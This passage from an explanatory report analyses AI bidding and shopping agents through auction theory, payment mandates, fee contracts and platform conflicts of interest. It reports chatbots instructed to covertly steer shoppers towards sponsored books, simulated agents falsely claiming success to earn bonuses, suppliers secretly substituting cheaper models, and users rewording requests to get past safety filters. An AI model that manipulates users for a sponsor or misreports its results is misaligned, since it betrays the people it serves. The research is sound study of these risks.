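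A second-price version isolates the effect of the cap, because without it an honest report would be best. Dube ran this version with one model from each provider, and all five bid the reported value up to a maximum of 300. For an item worth 200, the soft cap cuts an honest bid to 104 and reduces the surplus from 66.7 to 51.3. Falsely reporting a value of 300 raises the bid to 144 and the surplus to 61.4, recovering 10.1 of the loss. No report can recover the remaining 5.2. On average, the best report was 1.54 times the true value.

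### Telling the agent about the limit

An agent that knows about a limit before it bids can choose the best of the permitted bids. If the limit is 40, for example, it will bid 40 for an item worth 200. This makes the agent loyal in Dube's sense, so the user has no reason to lie to it.

The same five models bid under two versions of this arrangement. In one, Dube gave them the soft cap's formula and asked them to allow for it. In the other, they chose from four permitted bids: a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of the reported value. The table shows the average loss from honesty in the first-price auction:

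| Model | Cap applied after the bid | Model knows the formula | Model chooses from four bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 8.98 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.50 | 9.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 14.1 | 0 |

With the formula, a model had to work out that it should bid 190 for an item worth 200. Two of the models did this almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, and honest users lost more than when the model knew nothing about the cap. When the first two succeeded, the final bid was the same as it would have been without a cap, which is good for the user but defeats the purpose of a cap imposed to hold bids down.

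When the models chose from a list of permitted bids, the loss vanished for four of the five. The fifth, GPT-4o, overbid as described earlier. Dube takes the result as evidence that it matters whether a limit applies before or after the agent chooses. But the list always included the best bid, half the reported value, which the other four models had already been choosing. The list therefore didn't restrict them, and the test doesn't show how well they would choose from a list without the best bid.

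Dube also suggests reading the soft cap as a stand-in for a language model's safety layer, the training and filters that change some of its answers. If users can still get the original answer by rewording their requests, they have a reason to do so. This is an interpretation, since Dube imposed the cap and didn't measure any model's refusals. The setting was one simple auction against a single rival who never reacted.

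The comparison with safety filters also fails when a filter protects other people, because the best answer for the user may be the one the filter is meant to block. A filter that blocks it is working as intended, and the user's loss is not a flaw in the filter.

### Spending mandates

Language models sometimes break budgets that appear only in their instructions, so agents that pay with real money need limits that someone else enforces. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for such payments. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may do, and other companies check it before any payment goes through.

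AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two examples of purchases an agent could make while the user is away: a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint. If the user is present for the purchase, they approve the finished order and the payment directly.

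A checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate limits how it may pay, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the test for each of those limits. The main limits in the two mandates are:

| Limit | What the check requires | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment is no higher than a maximum, and no lower than a minimum if there is one | Hard cap on each payment |
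| Budget | This payment plus earlier ones under the mandate is within a maximum | Hard cap on the total |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within any maximum | Cap on frequency and number |
| Merchants or payees | The seller is on the list | List of permitted options |
| Line items | The order contains the listed items, or listed alternatives, in the right quantities and nothing else | List of permitted options |
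| Execution date | The payment falls between two dates | Time window |

A cap on each payment does little to limit the total. AP2's sample values include a maximum of $100.50 per payment and 12 monthly payments, which together would allow $1,206. Its sample budget of $1,000 would stop the agent before it made all 12 payments at the maximum. Caps for each payee have the same weakness, because each new payee brings a new budget. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires customers to set an overall ceiling when they add a payee to certain mandates.

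The merchant checks the order, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment, sometimes with the card network. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires them to use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, so no language model decides whether a purchase is within the limits. An agent must also wait for one purchase to be rejected before it tries another under the same mandate, so it can't approve several orders when the user wanted one.

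A purchase that fails a check is refused rather than reduced to fit the limit. This would matter in an auction if the agent didn't know about the limit. Suppose a bid above 40 is invalid and the agent bids half of what the user reports. A user who values an item at 200 and reports that honestly earns nothing, because the agent's bid of 100 is invalid. If the same user reports 80, the agent bids 40 and the user earns 21.3. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs, so it knows the limits and can shop within them. A user whose agent is loyal therefore has no reason to misreport what they want.

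If a purchase fails a check, the merchant or the company that supplies the payment details can bring the user back to approve it instead of rejecting the purchase. A $100 limit on shoes can then work as an instruction to ask before spending more.

A user's limit is also useful to a seller, who could raise the price to match it. AP2 puts the maximum amount in the payment mandate, which doesn't go to a company in its role as merchant. But a merchant that also processes its own payments could learn a customer's maximum. The price of that order is fixed by then, but the merchant could use the information next time.

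These arrangements are still developing. UCP, Google's protocol for shopping through agents, uses AP2 mandates only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them. Mastercard has published a similar specification called Verifiable Intent. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, said it would draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent to create a common standard.

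Mandates work best for conditions that a program can check, such as a price, a seller or a product number. A condition like "close to the main stage" is harder to check. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, but each one needs an exact procedure for deciding whether a purchase meets it. When a request doesn't name a specific product, the merchant can ask the user to confirm.

An agent can choose badly even within a mandate that captures every condition. An agent inclined to close deals can buy the shoes for $99 on the first day, although one that waited a week might have paid $80, and both purchases would pass every check.

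## Paying an agent for the right result

A human buyer who earned a share of any saving would have had a reason to wait a week for the $80 shoes. With software, it is less obvious who should get the share. The user can pay the firm that supplies the agent, or a developer can add the incentive to the agent's training reward. Someone can also promise the finished model a bonus in its instructions, though this may have no effect.

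Immorlica and colleagues assumed that money can't motivate an AI, but did not test this. Two years later, in *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assumed nearly the opposite, modelling an agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with the firms that provide them. A firm that profits from cheaper work may design or train its agents to do cheaper work.

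The two assumptions are compatible if the money goes to the firm. A payment can then influence what the firm builds, although the user may not see a difference until the next version of the agent. As preliminary evidence, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a drop in the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the drop to two changes: the model began deciding how long to think, and the default effort setting became medium. These changes lowered Anthropic's costs, as the theory predicts, but they also made the tool faster, which many users want.

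### What each fee rewards

In the running example of a first-price auction for an item worth 200, the supplier might decide how the agent bids, up to a maximum of 200. If the supplier receives a share s of the surplus, its expected fee is s(v − b)F(b) and the user keeps (1 − s)(v − b)F(b). Both are fixed fractions of the same amount, so the same bid is best for both, however the rival behaves. In this example, that bid is 100.

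Other fees lead to other bids:

| Supplier's fee | Supplier's best bid | Supplier's expected fee | User's expected surplus after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the surplus | 100 | 3.3 | 30.0 |
| 10% of the price | 200 | 13.3 | −13.3 |
| 10 for each win | 200 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| 3.3 for each auction, won or lost | Any | 3.3 | −3.3 to 30.0 |

A supplier paid a commission on the price or a fee per win earns most when its agent places the highest bid allowed, because a higher bid raises both the price and the chance of winning. A fixed fee gives the supplier no reason to prefer one bid over another.

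A small fee per win can badly distort bids when the supplier also gets a share of the surplus. If the share is s and the fee is k, the supplier earns s(v − b) + k from a win, which equals s(v + k/s − b). The supplier therefore bids as if each win carried a bonus of k/s. With a 10% share, a fee of 6 has the same effect as a bonus of 60 and raises the bid from 100 to 130.

Commissions work better for sellers, because the seller, like the agent, wants a high price. Suppose a user would rather keep an item than sell it for less than 100, and the most a buyer will pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The best asking price is 200, which gives the user an expected surplus of 33.3 before the fee. An agent on commission asks for 150, because its commission depends on the sale price and not on what the item is worth to the user, and the surplus falls to 25. An agent that earns a fixed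 fee per sale asks for the lowest price the user permits, 100, which leaves no surplus.

A share of the surplus gives the supplier a reason to want the right bid, but it may not make the supplier spend enough to find it. Suppose a better model would cost the supplier an extra $0.50 per purchase and raise the surplus by $3. With a 10% share, the supplier would earn only $0.30 more, so it would keep the cheaper model. Its share would have to exceed one-sixth for the better model to be worth the extra cost.

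Most AI suppliers charge by the token (a short piece of text the model reads or writes) or sell subscriptions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that charging by the token can reward wordiness, while subscriptions can reward cutting the cost of the work. They also describe a move towards outcome-based pricing, in which the customer pays for results. Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses, for example, suggests paying a recruitment agent one amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire.

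Both payments are fees per result. A buying agent on similar terms would earn its supplier the same amount for each completed purchase, whether the price was good or bad. Customers may also struggle to get better terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few suppliers dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will negotiate payment by results.

### A fee on a value only the user knows

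The supplier can't calculate a share of the surplus without knowing what the item is worth to the user. If it relies on the user's report, the user can reduce the fee by understating the value. Suppose the agent bids half the reported value t, and the supplier takes a share s of the reported surplus:

1. If the agent wins, the user pays a price of t/2. The reported surplus is also t/2, so the fee is st/2.
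2. The user therefore pays (1 + s)t/2 in total, and wins with probability t/600.
3. The user's expected surplus after the fee is (v − (1 + s)t/2) × t/600.
4. The slope of this expression is (v − (1 + s)t)/600, which is zero at t = v/(1 + s).

With a share of 10% and an item worth 200, the user does best to report about 182. The agent then bids 91 instead of 100. The lie costs the supplier more than it gains the user, and the difference grows with the share:

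| Supplier's share | User's best report | Agent's bid | User's expected surplus, honest report | User's expected surplus, best report | Supplier's expected fee, honest report | Supplier's expected fee, best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 91 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 154 | 77 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 133 | 67 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 7.4 |

If the supplier's share is 10%, the user gains only 0.3 by lying, and many users wouldn't bother. But a share that small gives the supplier little reason to spend money on better bidding, and a larger one makes lying more profitable for the user.

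The fee also gives users a reason to underreport their value in the second-price auction, where an honest report would otherwise be best. If the agent bids whatever value the user reports, the user's best report with these numbers is again v/(1 + s). With a 10% share, an honest user ends up with 60.0 and a user who reports 182 ends up with 60.6.

The supplier doesn't need to know how much the user values a purchase if the user will make it anyway. Suppose someone pays $80 a month for a phone plan, intends to keep it, and has an agent negotiate the price down to $60. They save $20 a month whatever the plan is worth to them, and their old bills show what they used to pay. A supplier that took a quarter of the first year's $240 saving would earn $60. Similarly, a shop that buys stock to resell has records of what it earned on each item, so a supplier could take a share of the recorded profit.

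### Work that the fee doesn't measure

The agent might also get the phone bill down to $60 by accepting less data or a two-year contract. The bill shows the lower price, but the user may not notice the worse terms for months.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 with their multitask model. A worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, strong incentives for the more measurable task draw effort away from the rest. Even an employer who can measure one task well may then do better with weak incentives or a fixed wage.

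Suppose the phone agent's supplier will use eight units of computing for each customer. Using x units to bargain saves the customer 10√x dollars, and using y units to check the terms saves them 10√y dollars in unwanted costs. An even split is best for the customer and saves $20 from each task, or $40 in total. If the supplier earns a share of the reduction in the bill, it puts all eight units into bargaining. The bill then falls by $28.28 instead of $20, which looks better, but the customer's total saving drops by almost $12.

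A supplier paid a fixed fee has no reason to favour either task, so it might as well split the computing evenly. This assumes it would do the work without a bonus. A supplier that would otherwise do almost nothing may serve the customer better if it gets a share of the price reduction, even if it ignores the terms. The loss also disappears if computing is cheap enough that more bargaining doesn't reduce the computing left for checking, though the supplier still gains nothing by checking.

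A user could reduce the distortion by measuring more of the result. For a physical product, the user might withhold part of the supplier's fee until the return period ends. The user could also hire one supplier to negotiate and another to check the terms. Holmström and Milgrom's model supports separating tasks in this way when some are much easier to measure than others. But both remedies add costs, and a product can disappoint its buyer long after the return period ends.

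### Checking what the supplier did

With a fee on reported surplus, the supplier can't see the user's value, and the user usually can't see how much work the supplier did. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish the first problem, hidden information, from the second, hidden action, which economists call moral hazard. In their example of hidden action, a miner finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold. The larger find comes two times in three if the miner works hard, but only one time in three if the miner shirks. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, working hard earns the miner about $33 more on average than shirking. If the effort costs the miner less than that, the bonus works, and the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

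In economics, a contract is a payment scheme that ties an agent's pay to its performance and the value it creates (*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026). *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to suppliers that may secretly use a cheaper model than the customer wants. The customer gets a rough indication of quality for free and can then pay for a more careful check. The contract states which results the customer will check and how much the supplier earns in each case.

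They worked out the best contract of this kind from published data on how three OpenAI models answered 805 questions. The free indication was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the careful check compared it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an answer was worth $2 to the customer if it compared favourably. The best contract pays the supplier:

- $0.03 for a long answer, which the customer doesn't check
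- $0.47 for a short answer that passes the check
- nothing for a short answer that fails it

Under this contract, the supplier earns most by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The customer's expected gain is $1.00, which is 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't decide case by case whether to check. Long answers earn little partly because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tends to write more than GPT-4o. The researchers calculated these payments from the data and did not offer the contract to a supplier.

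Checking a supplier's work can cost the customer as much as it gains them. In one example, careful work costs the supplier $1 and brings the customer $2, and a $1 check reveals whether the supplier did it. The customer must pay $1 for the work and $1 for the check, which leaves them with nothing. Without the check, the supplier would do cheaper work that brings the customer nothing.

In theory, random checks could almost eliminate this cost. If the customer checks half as often but pays twice as much for a good result, the supplier expects the same pay and the customer spends half as much on checking. The customer could repeat this until checking cost almost nothing, but the supplier would then almost never be paid, and when it was, the customer would owe a sum that few could afford. Saig and colleagues therefore study more realistic rules, such as one under which a check can lower the payment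 but never raise it.

Finding the best contract is also hard in general. They prove that a computer can find it quickly when the number of models is small and fixed. If the two evaluations are independent, a computer can also quickly find the best contract for getting the supplier to use its most expensive model. Without such restrictions, even finding a contract that comes within a fixed factor of the customer's best result is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

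### Contracts for agents that learn

A negotiation or advertising campaign involves many decisions, and the user may want to reward progress before the end. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend contracts to agents that learn over a series of steps:

1. The principal sees the current situation and offers a payment for each possible outcome of the next step.
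2. The agent sees the offer and chooses an action, which the principal can't observe.
3. The outcome determines the payment and the next situation.

In their example, one action costs the agent 0.8 and leads to a good outcome 90% of the time, while another is free and does so 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the agent acts only once and is paid w for a good outcome, the costly action is at least as good for it as the free one when 0.9w − 0.8 ≥ 0.1w, so w must be at least 1. The principal earns 0.50 on average by paying 1, compared with 0.16 by paying nothing.

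This calculation leaves no margin for error. If the principal offers 0.99, the agent switches to the free action and the principal's average falls to 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues suggest small extra payments to guard against such mistakes, and prove a limit on how much the principal can then lose if both sides' estimates are slightly wrong.

The method finds the agent's best response to the current payments, then the best payments given that response, and repeats. In a game with T steps, it provably takes at most T + 1 rounds to reach an equilibrium in which neither side could do better by changing its plan at any point in the game. The proof assumes exact calculations. In simulated games with random pay-offs, where the software had to learn from experience, the principal's earnings came within 1–2% of the best possible.

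The researchers then added a principal to the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so the total is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. Agents that learn separately tend to collect both colours. The principal learned to prevent this with payments equal to just over 30% of the agents' total earnings. When the researchers spent the same proportion on a simpler scheme that gave agents a constant share of the total, the agents earned much less.

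These agents respond to payments because the researchers add each payment directly to the reward that the agents learn to maximise. A user who pays a supplier can't control the agent's reward in this way. While learning, the principal also used the agents' estimates of their future rewards, which a supplier might not share. In the Coin Game, the principal could also see every action, so that experiment didn't test whether payments work when actions are hidden.

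### Promising a bonus to a finished model

Once a language model has been trained, its instructions are usually its only source of information about its pay. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market with two kinds of contract, and the model's instructions specify which one applies. Under one, an agent that bids $50 for a job and wins it earns the full $50. Under the other, its pay depends on how well it does the job, so it earns $40 if it scores 80%.

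*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether a promise of this kind improves results. A language model did 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time and answering questions about documents, and a program checked the answers. The model succeeded on 54 tasks with ordinary instructions and on 52 when the instructions said that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

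The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The model did each task only once under each set of instructions, and three of the four types of task were so easy that the model never failed them. Su also didn't pay anything, writing that "we cannot pay a language model", so the experiment tested only the promise of a bonus.

In a separate simulation, Su gave agents a bonus whenever they claimed to have succeeded, without checking the claim. The rate of real success rose only from 54.4% to 54.7%, and after counting the bonuses as a cost, the user lost money overall. Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so this illustrates the theory and isn't evidence about real models. In the experiment with real models, false claims of success were rare.

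Su did get better results by changing the resources instead of the promise. A stronger model with more time to think handled the more valuable tasks, and any failed attempt got one retry with feedback. All 60 tasks then succeeded with either set of instructions. The whole improvement came from 15 scheduling tasks, of which the original model had completed 9 with ordinary instructions. At the prices Su assumed, the work cost 4.8 times as much.

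## Whom the agent serves and how to check

Many users get their bidding agent from the company that runs the market. Google sells ads, supplies software that bids for them, and reports how well the ads worked. Amazon's shopping assistant recommends products from Amazon's own shop. An agent may also serve the interests of parties other than the user, such as advertisers and the companies that supply the agent or its model. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals", and the user may not know about their influence.

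### Google's change to target-based bidding

On August 17, 2026, Google changed how its autobidders treat a target when the advertiser's budget is too small to buy all the ads that would meet it. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target cost per acquisition of $10 that has recently been paying $5. After the change, its average cost moves closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. Google did not change advertisers' targets or budgets, but from July 6 it offered a tool to set targets to match recent results.

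Before the change, according to the marketing agency 97th Floor, Google could favour the auctions where it was most confident of getting results efficiently when a campaign had a small budget. A campaign with a $100 target might therefore pay $70 per lead.

A value maximiser should behave this way. Aggarwal and colleagues derive the best bid in second-price auctions for an agent with both a budget and a target T:

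bⱼ = (1 + Tα)vⱼ / (α + β)

As before, vⱼ is the expected number of sales from auction j. α is the number of extra sales the agent could buy if the target allowed one more dollar of spending, and β is the number it could buy with one more dollar of budget. If only the budget restricts the agent, α is zero and the best bid is vⱼ/β, whatever the target. An agent that pays $10 per sale when the same budget could have bought sales at $5 each is not getting the most sales for the money.

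Take the earlier advertiser who earns $12 from each sale and can buy 100 sales at $5 each and another 50 at $20. Suppose the old agent bought the cheapest sales first, while the new one always averages exactly $10, because it bids for both kinds of ad and sits out some of the auctions:

| Budget | Sales, old agent | Average cost, old agent | Surplus, old agent | Sales, new agent | Average cost, new agent | Surplus, new agent |
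|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | $5 | $700 | 50 | $10 | $100 |
| $1,000 | 125 | $8 | $500 | 100 | $10 | $200 |
| $1,500 | 150 | $10 | $300 | 150 | $10 | $300 |

Google's reason for the change is predictability. Its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* describes the old behaviour as confusing because results could shift when an advertiser adjusted its budget. In the table, the old agent's average cost doubles as the budget grows, while the new agent's stays at $10 and its sales rise in proportion to the budget. But the new agent gives the advertiser a lower surplus than the old one at every budget below $1,500.

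The new behaviour also makes the marginal cost harder to see. With the old agent, raising the budget from $500 to $1,000 brought 25 more sales at $20 each, a clear sign that the advertiser was spending too much. With the new agent, the same increase brings 50 more sales at $10 each, which looks like a good investment. The surplus rises from $100 to $200, but lowering the target to $5 would raise it to $700 without any increase in the budget.

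The table probably overstates the effect, since Google says only that results will come closer to the target. Optmyzr, which sells software for managing ad campaigns, notes that Google hasn't published exactly how the new system works. Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, has said affected campaigns may bid differently and enter different auctions.

Google denies that the change directly increases spending, since budgets still apply. That is consistent with the table, where an advertiser with $500 spends the same amount as before and gets half as many sales. Spending rises only if the advertiser responds with a larger budget. Google does recommend setting a daily budget "comfortably higher" than average daily spending.

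Advertisers objected soon after the announcement on June 15, and Google issued public clarifications, according to TechWyse's *Google Issues Formal Clarification on Smart Bidding Change That Could Raise CPAs*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) predicted that advertisers would pay more.

Toni Poulain, an executive at the advertising agency Goodway Group, makes a broader criticism in *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*. Poulain argues that advertisers had mistaken the target for a maximum that Google would try to stay below, when it was "a price the advertiser has said it is willing to pay". Google earns more when advertisers spend more, so Poulain sees no reason to expect its agent to favour the advertiser when their interests conflict. Poulain also says that Google announced the change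 openly and that the algorithm is working as designed.

Agencies are interested parties too. Goodway sells the human judgement that Poulain says advertisers need, and the article gives no results from campaigns after the change. Poulain acknowledges the conflict, writing that an agency can't claim to be independent if it profits from higher spending or simply passes on the platform's recommendations.

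An advertiser can get much of the old behaviour back by lowering the target to what it has been paying. It can also switch to a strategy that maximises sales within the budget, without a target. In the example, switching would restore the old agent's results, but nothing would stop the average cost from rising further in a more expensive market. Before the change, an advertiser could combine a tight budget with a loose target, which Optmyzr calls "a useful form of dual control", and get cheap sales along with some protection against high prices.

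### Why profit-seekers use these agents

Aggarwal and colleagues ask why advertisers who want profit use target-based agents, when an agent that limits marginal cost would seem to serve them better. One informal answer, which draws on Bichler and Paulsen's work, is that a firm's decision-makers give the advertising department a simple goal and clear limits to reduce risk.

The other answer is Mehta and Perlroth's result about platforms that can change the auction rules after seeing the bids. A target helps the advertiser in that case, as an example shows. Suppose an advertiser with no rivals earns $15 from each sale. The platform has 1,000 ad views with a 4% chance of a sale each and 1,000 with a 1% chance, and it charges the same minimum price for every view.

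| What the agent limits | When the platform sets the price | Price per view | Sales | Spending | Advertiser's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost, to $15 | Before the bids, for good | 20 cents | 40 | $200 | $400 |
| Marginal cost, to $15 | After the bids | 60 cents | 40 | $600 | $0 |
| Marginal cost, to $10 | After the bids | 40 cents | 40 | $400 | $200 |
| Average cost, to $8 | After the bids | 20 cents | 50 | $400 | $350 |

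When the platform keeps to its price, the agent that limits marginal cost does best. It buys only the better views, because at 20 cents each the others would cost $20 per sale. But the platform can learn from the agent's bids how much it could charge. With an honest limit of $15, the agent bids 60 cents for a better view, so the platform raises its price to 60 cents and takes the whole surplus.

The advertiser can protect some of its surplus by understating what a sale is worth. It spends $400 either way, but gets 40 sales with a limit of $10 and 50 with an average limit of $8. Under the $8 limit, the platform earns $8 per sale, up to 50 sales, so it earns most by setting a price low enough for the agent to buy every view.

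The platform can also gain from this arrangement. Mehta and Perlroth found that if it offered only agents that limit marginal cost, advertisers would understate their values so much that the platform would earn less than it does with target-based agents. Both sides may therefore prefer targets, at least when the platform can't commit to its own rules.

These results show a possible motive but don't establish why any platform made its choice. Everyone who wrote the survey worked at Google, including Mehta and Perlroth. The theory also concerns changes to the auction, whereas Google says it changed only the bidding in August 2026. A $10 target still gave an advertiser some protection against paying much more than $10 on average, but none against a rise to $10 if the advertiser had come to rely on paying $5.

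A platform also knows things about its users that advertisers don't, which is another reason to use its agent. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Bergemann and others in which profit-seeking advertisers rely on an autobidder that has such data. In this model, outcomes on sales channels outside the platform are less efficient, and consumers there are worse off, than if the advertisers had the data and bid for themselves. An advertiser that judges the agent by the advertiser's own results wouldn't see these effects.

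An advertiser that uses several channels still has to decide how much to spend on each. According to the survey, Deng and others proved that setting a budget for each channel can maximize total sales, while setting only a target for each can fall arbitrarily far short of that maximum. Google's change makes channel budgets less effective for campaigns that also have a target, because a small budget no longer makes the agent concentrate on the cheapest sales.

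### Sponsored recommendations

Advertisers can at least see their average cost, but a shopper who asks a chatbot for advice may see only the products it mentions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer shoppers towards products its operator wants to promote.

Researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the titles as "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search engine that ranked those titles higher. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which titles the system had favoured.

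| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored title | Accuracy in identifying sponsored titles |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored titles ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored titles | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

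Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20% of the time. Placing those titles first made little difference, but active persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with the search engine. The five models did not differ significantly.

The accuracy figures include a zero for each participant who noticed no bias, and most noticed none. When the chatbot promoted titles without a warning, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but 80.1% of the titles that group named were sponsored.

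The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points, which would still leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored title. The experiment tested the warning and labels only together, so it can't show what either would do alone.

It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that people largely stood by their choices. But most participants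 in every group preferred the dollar, so the test is a weak measure of how much they valued the books.

The sponsored titles were also a random fifth of the catalogue, so on average they should have been as good as the rest. A real sponsor might promote a product for its high profit margin, at the buyer's expense. On the other hand, the researchers told the models to persuade people, so the experiment shows only what a supplier could do.

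A chatbot can also encourage people to buy more than they had planned. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks a chatbot about a nearby weekend trip. The chatbot mentions the unpredictable weather, suggests somewhere sunnier that is a short flight away, and directs the person to an affiliated travel agent. In a laboratory experiment that ProMarket describes, 265 people each had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon. Those who relied on conversational AI for advice tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products.

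An agent with permission to buy doesn't have to persuade the customer to make each purchase. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026. It draws on a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products, and includes an earlier feature that buys from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon has a reason to steer these purchases and doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs their interests against Amazon's profit margins and advertising relationships, but they don't show that Amazon does steer them.

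### Agents that can't see every shop

An independent agent would avoid some of these conflicts, but some sellers block agents they don't control. Stocker and Lehr note that agents can help shoppers find better prices and switch platforms only if the agents can access the relevant information. They add that sellers may resist because many websites earn money from human attention and lose that income when software does the browsing.

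Suppose a pair of shoes costs $80 at a shop that blocks the agent and $95 at the cheapest shop that doesn't. The agent buys the shoes for $95 and truthfully reports that it found nothing cheaper. It is loyal by Dube's definition, because it chose the best action available to it, but its user pays $15 more than the first shop charges. The first shop's own agent would have found the $80 price, but it might not mention another shop selling the shoes for $70.

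### Testing whether lying pays

Users are poor judges of how well their agents serve them. Most of the people Salvi and colleagues steered didn't notice, and people in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse deals. A more systematic check is to measure how much a user could gain by misreporting to the agent, since a user of a loyal agent could gain nothing. For a single-item auction, the test works as follows:

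1. Choose a true value for the user, and draw rivals' bids at random from the range that is typical of the market.
2. Give the agent the true value and record its bid. Then do the same with many false values.
3. Calculate what the user would earn from each bid, always using the true value.
4. Average the results over many draws, and subtract the honest report's average from the best average.
5. Repeat this for other true values and record the largest gain.

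Dube proposes putting the result into a certificate that would name the agent's version and state, with a given level of confidence, the most any user could gain by lying.

More precise certificates need many more samples. If the gain from a particular lie varies between auctions with a standard deviation of $50, a test of 10,000 auctions measures the average gain to within about $1 (with 95% confidence). Measuring it to within 50 cents takes 40,000 auctions. In Dube's general formula, the number of samples rises with precision in the same way, and is also higher for agents whose behaviour is more complex. An autobidder that multiplies every value by a single number is among the easiest to test.

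Sampling is necessary because nobody can calculate the exact gain for most realistic agents. The average depends on every combination of values the rivals might have, and 50 rivals with two possible values each have about a million billion combinations. Simple auctions allow shortcuts, such as the formula F(b) in the running example, but Dube's proof means that no shortcut is likely to work in every case.

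Even confirming that users can never gain by lying is hard. A single profitable lie would disprove it, so the check may have to rule out every possible lie. This is manageable when all the reports and bids fit in a table of reasonable size, as with an agent that takes a whole-dollar value, but not when the agent reads free text.

### Why estimates run low

A test can miss the best lie even if it accurately measures every lie it tries. Suppose one in 1,000 possible descriptions of what the user wants would get a much better result than an honest description. A test that tries 500 random descriptions has a 61% chance of missing all the better ones and reporting that honesty is best. Running more auctions with the same 500 descriptions would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

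Dube recommends that the tester calculate the best lie exactly when an agent is simple enough to analyse mathematically. For other agents, the tester can start the search from many different points to reduce the chance of missing the best lie. Dube also recommends adding a margin for sampling error, so that the certificate is more likely to overstate the possible gain than understate it.

Dube writes that the certified figure can then only exceed the true gain. That claim is too strong for language models, because a search from many starting points may still miss the best wording. In a certificate for such an agent, the tester can reliably report the best lie they found but can't rule out a better one.

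Random variation can push the estimate the other way because, as with the choice among trained policies, the lie with the best average result did well partly by luck. Testing that lie again on new auctions corrects this error but doesn't account for lies the tester never tried.

### When the agent changes

A certificate applies only to the version of the agent that the tester examined. Google's $10 target meant something different after August 17, so a test from July could not have shown how users should report afterwards. Google announced that change, but suppliers can update language models without notice. Dube tested most of the 25 models under names that their suppliers could later assign to different versions.

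Small updates needn't require a new test every time. Suppose that changing any agent's bid by $1 changes a user's payoff by at most L dollars, and that an update changes no bid by more than Δ. Dube proves that the most a user can gain by lying then rises by at most

2LnΔ

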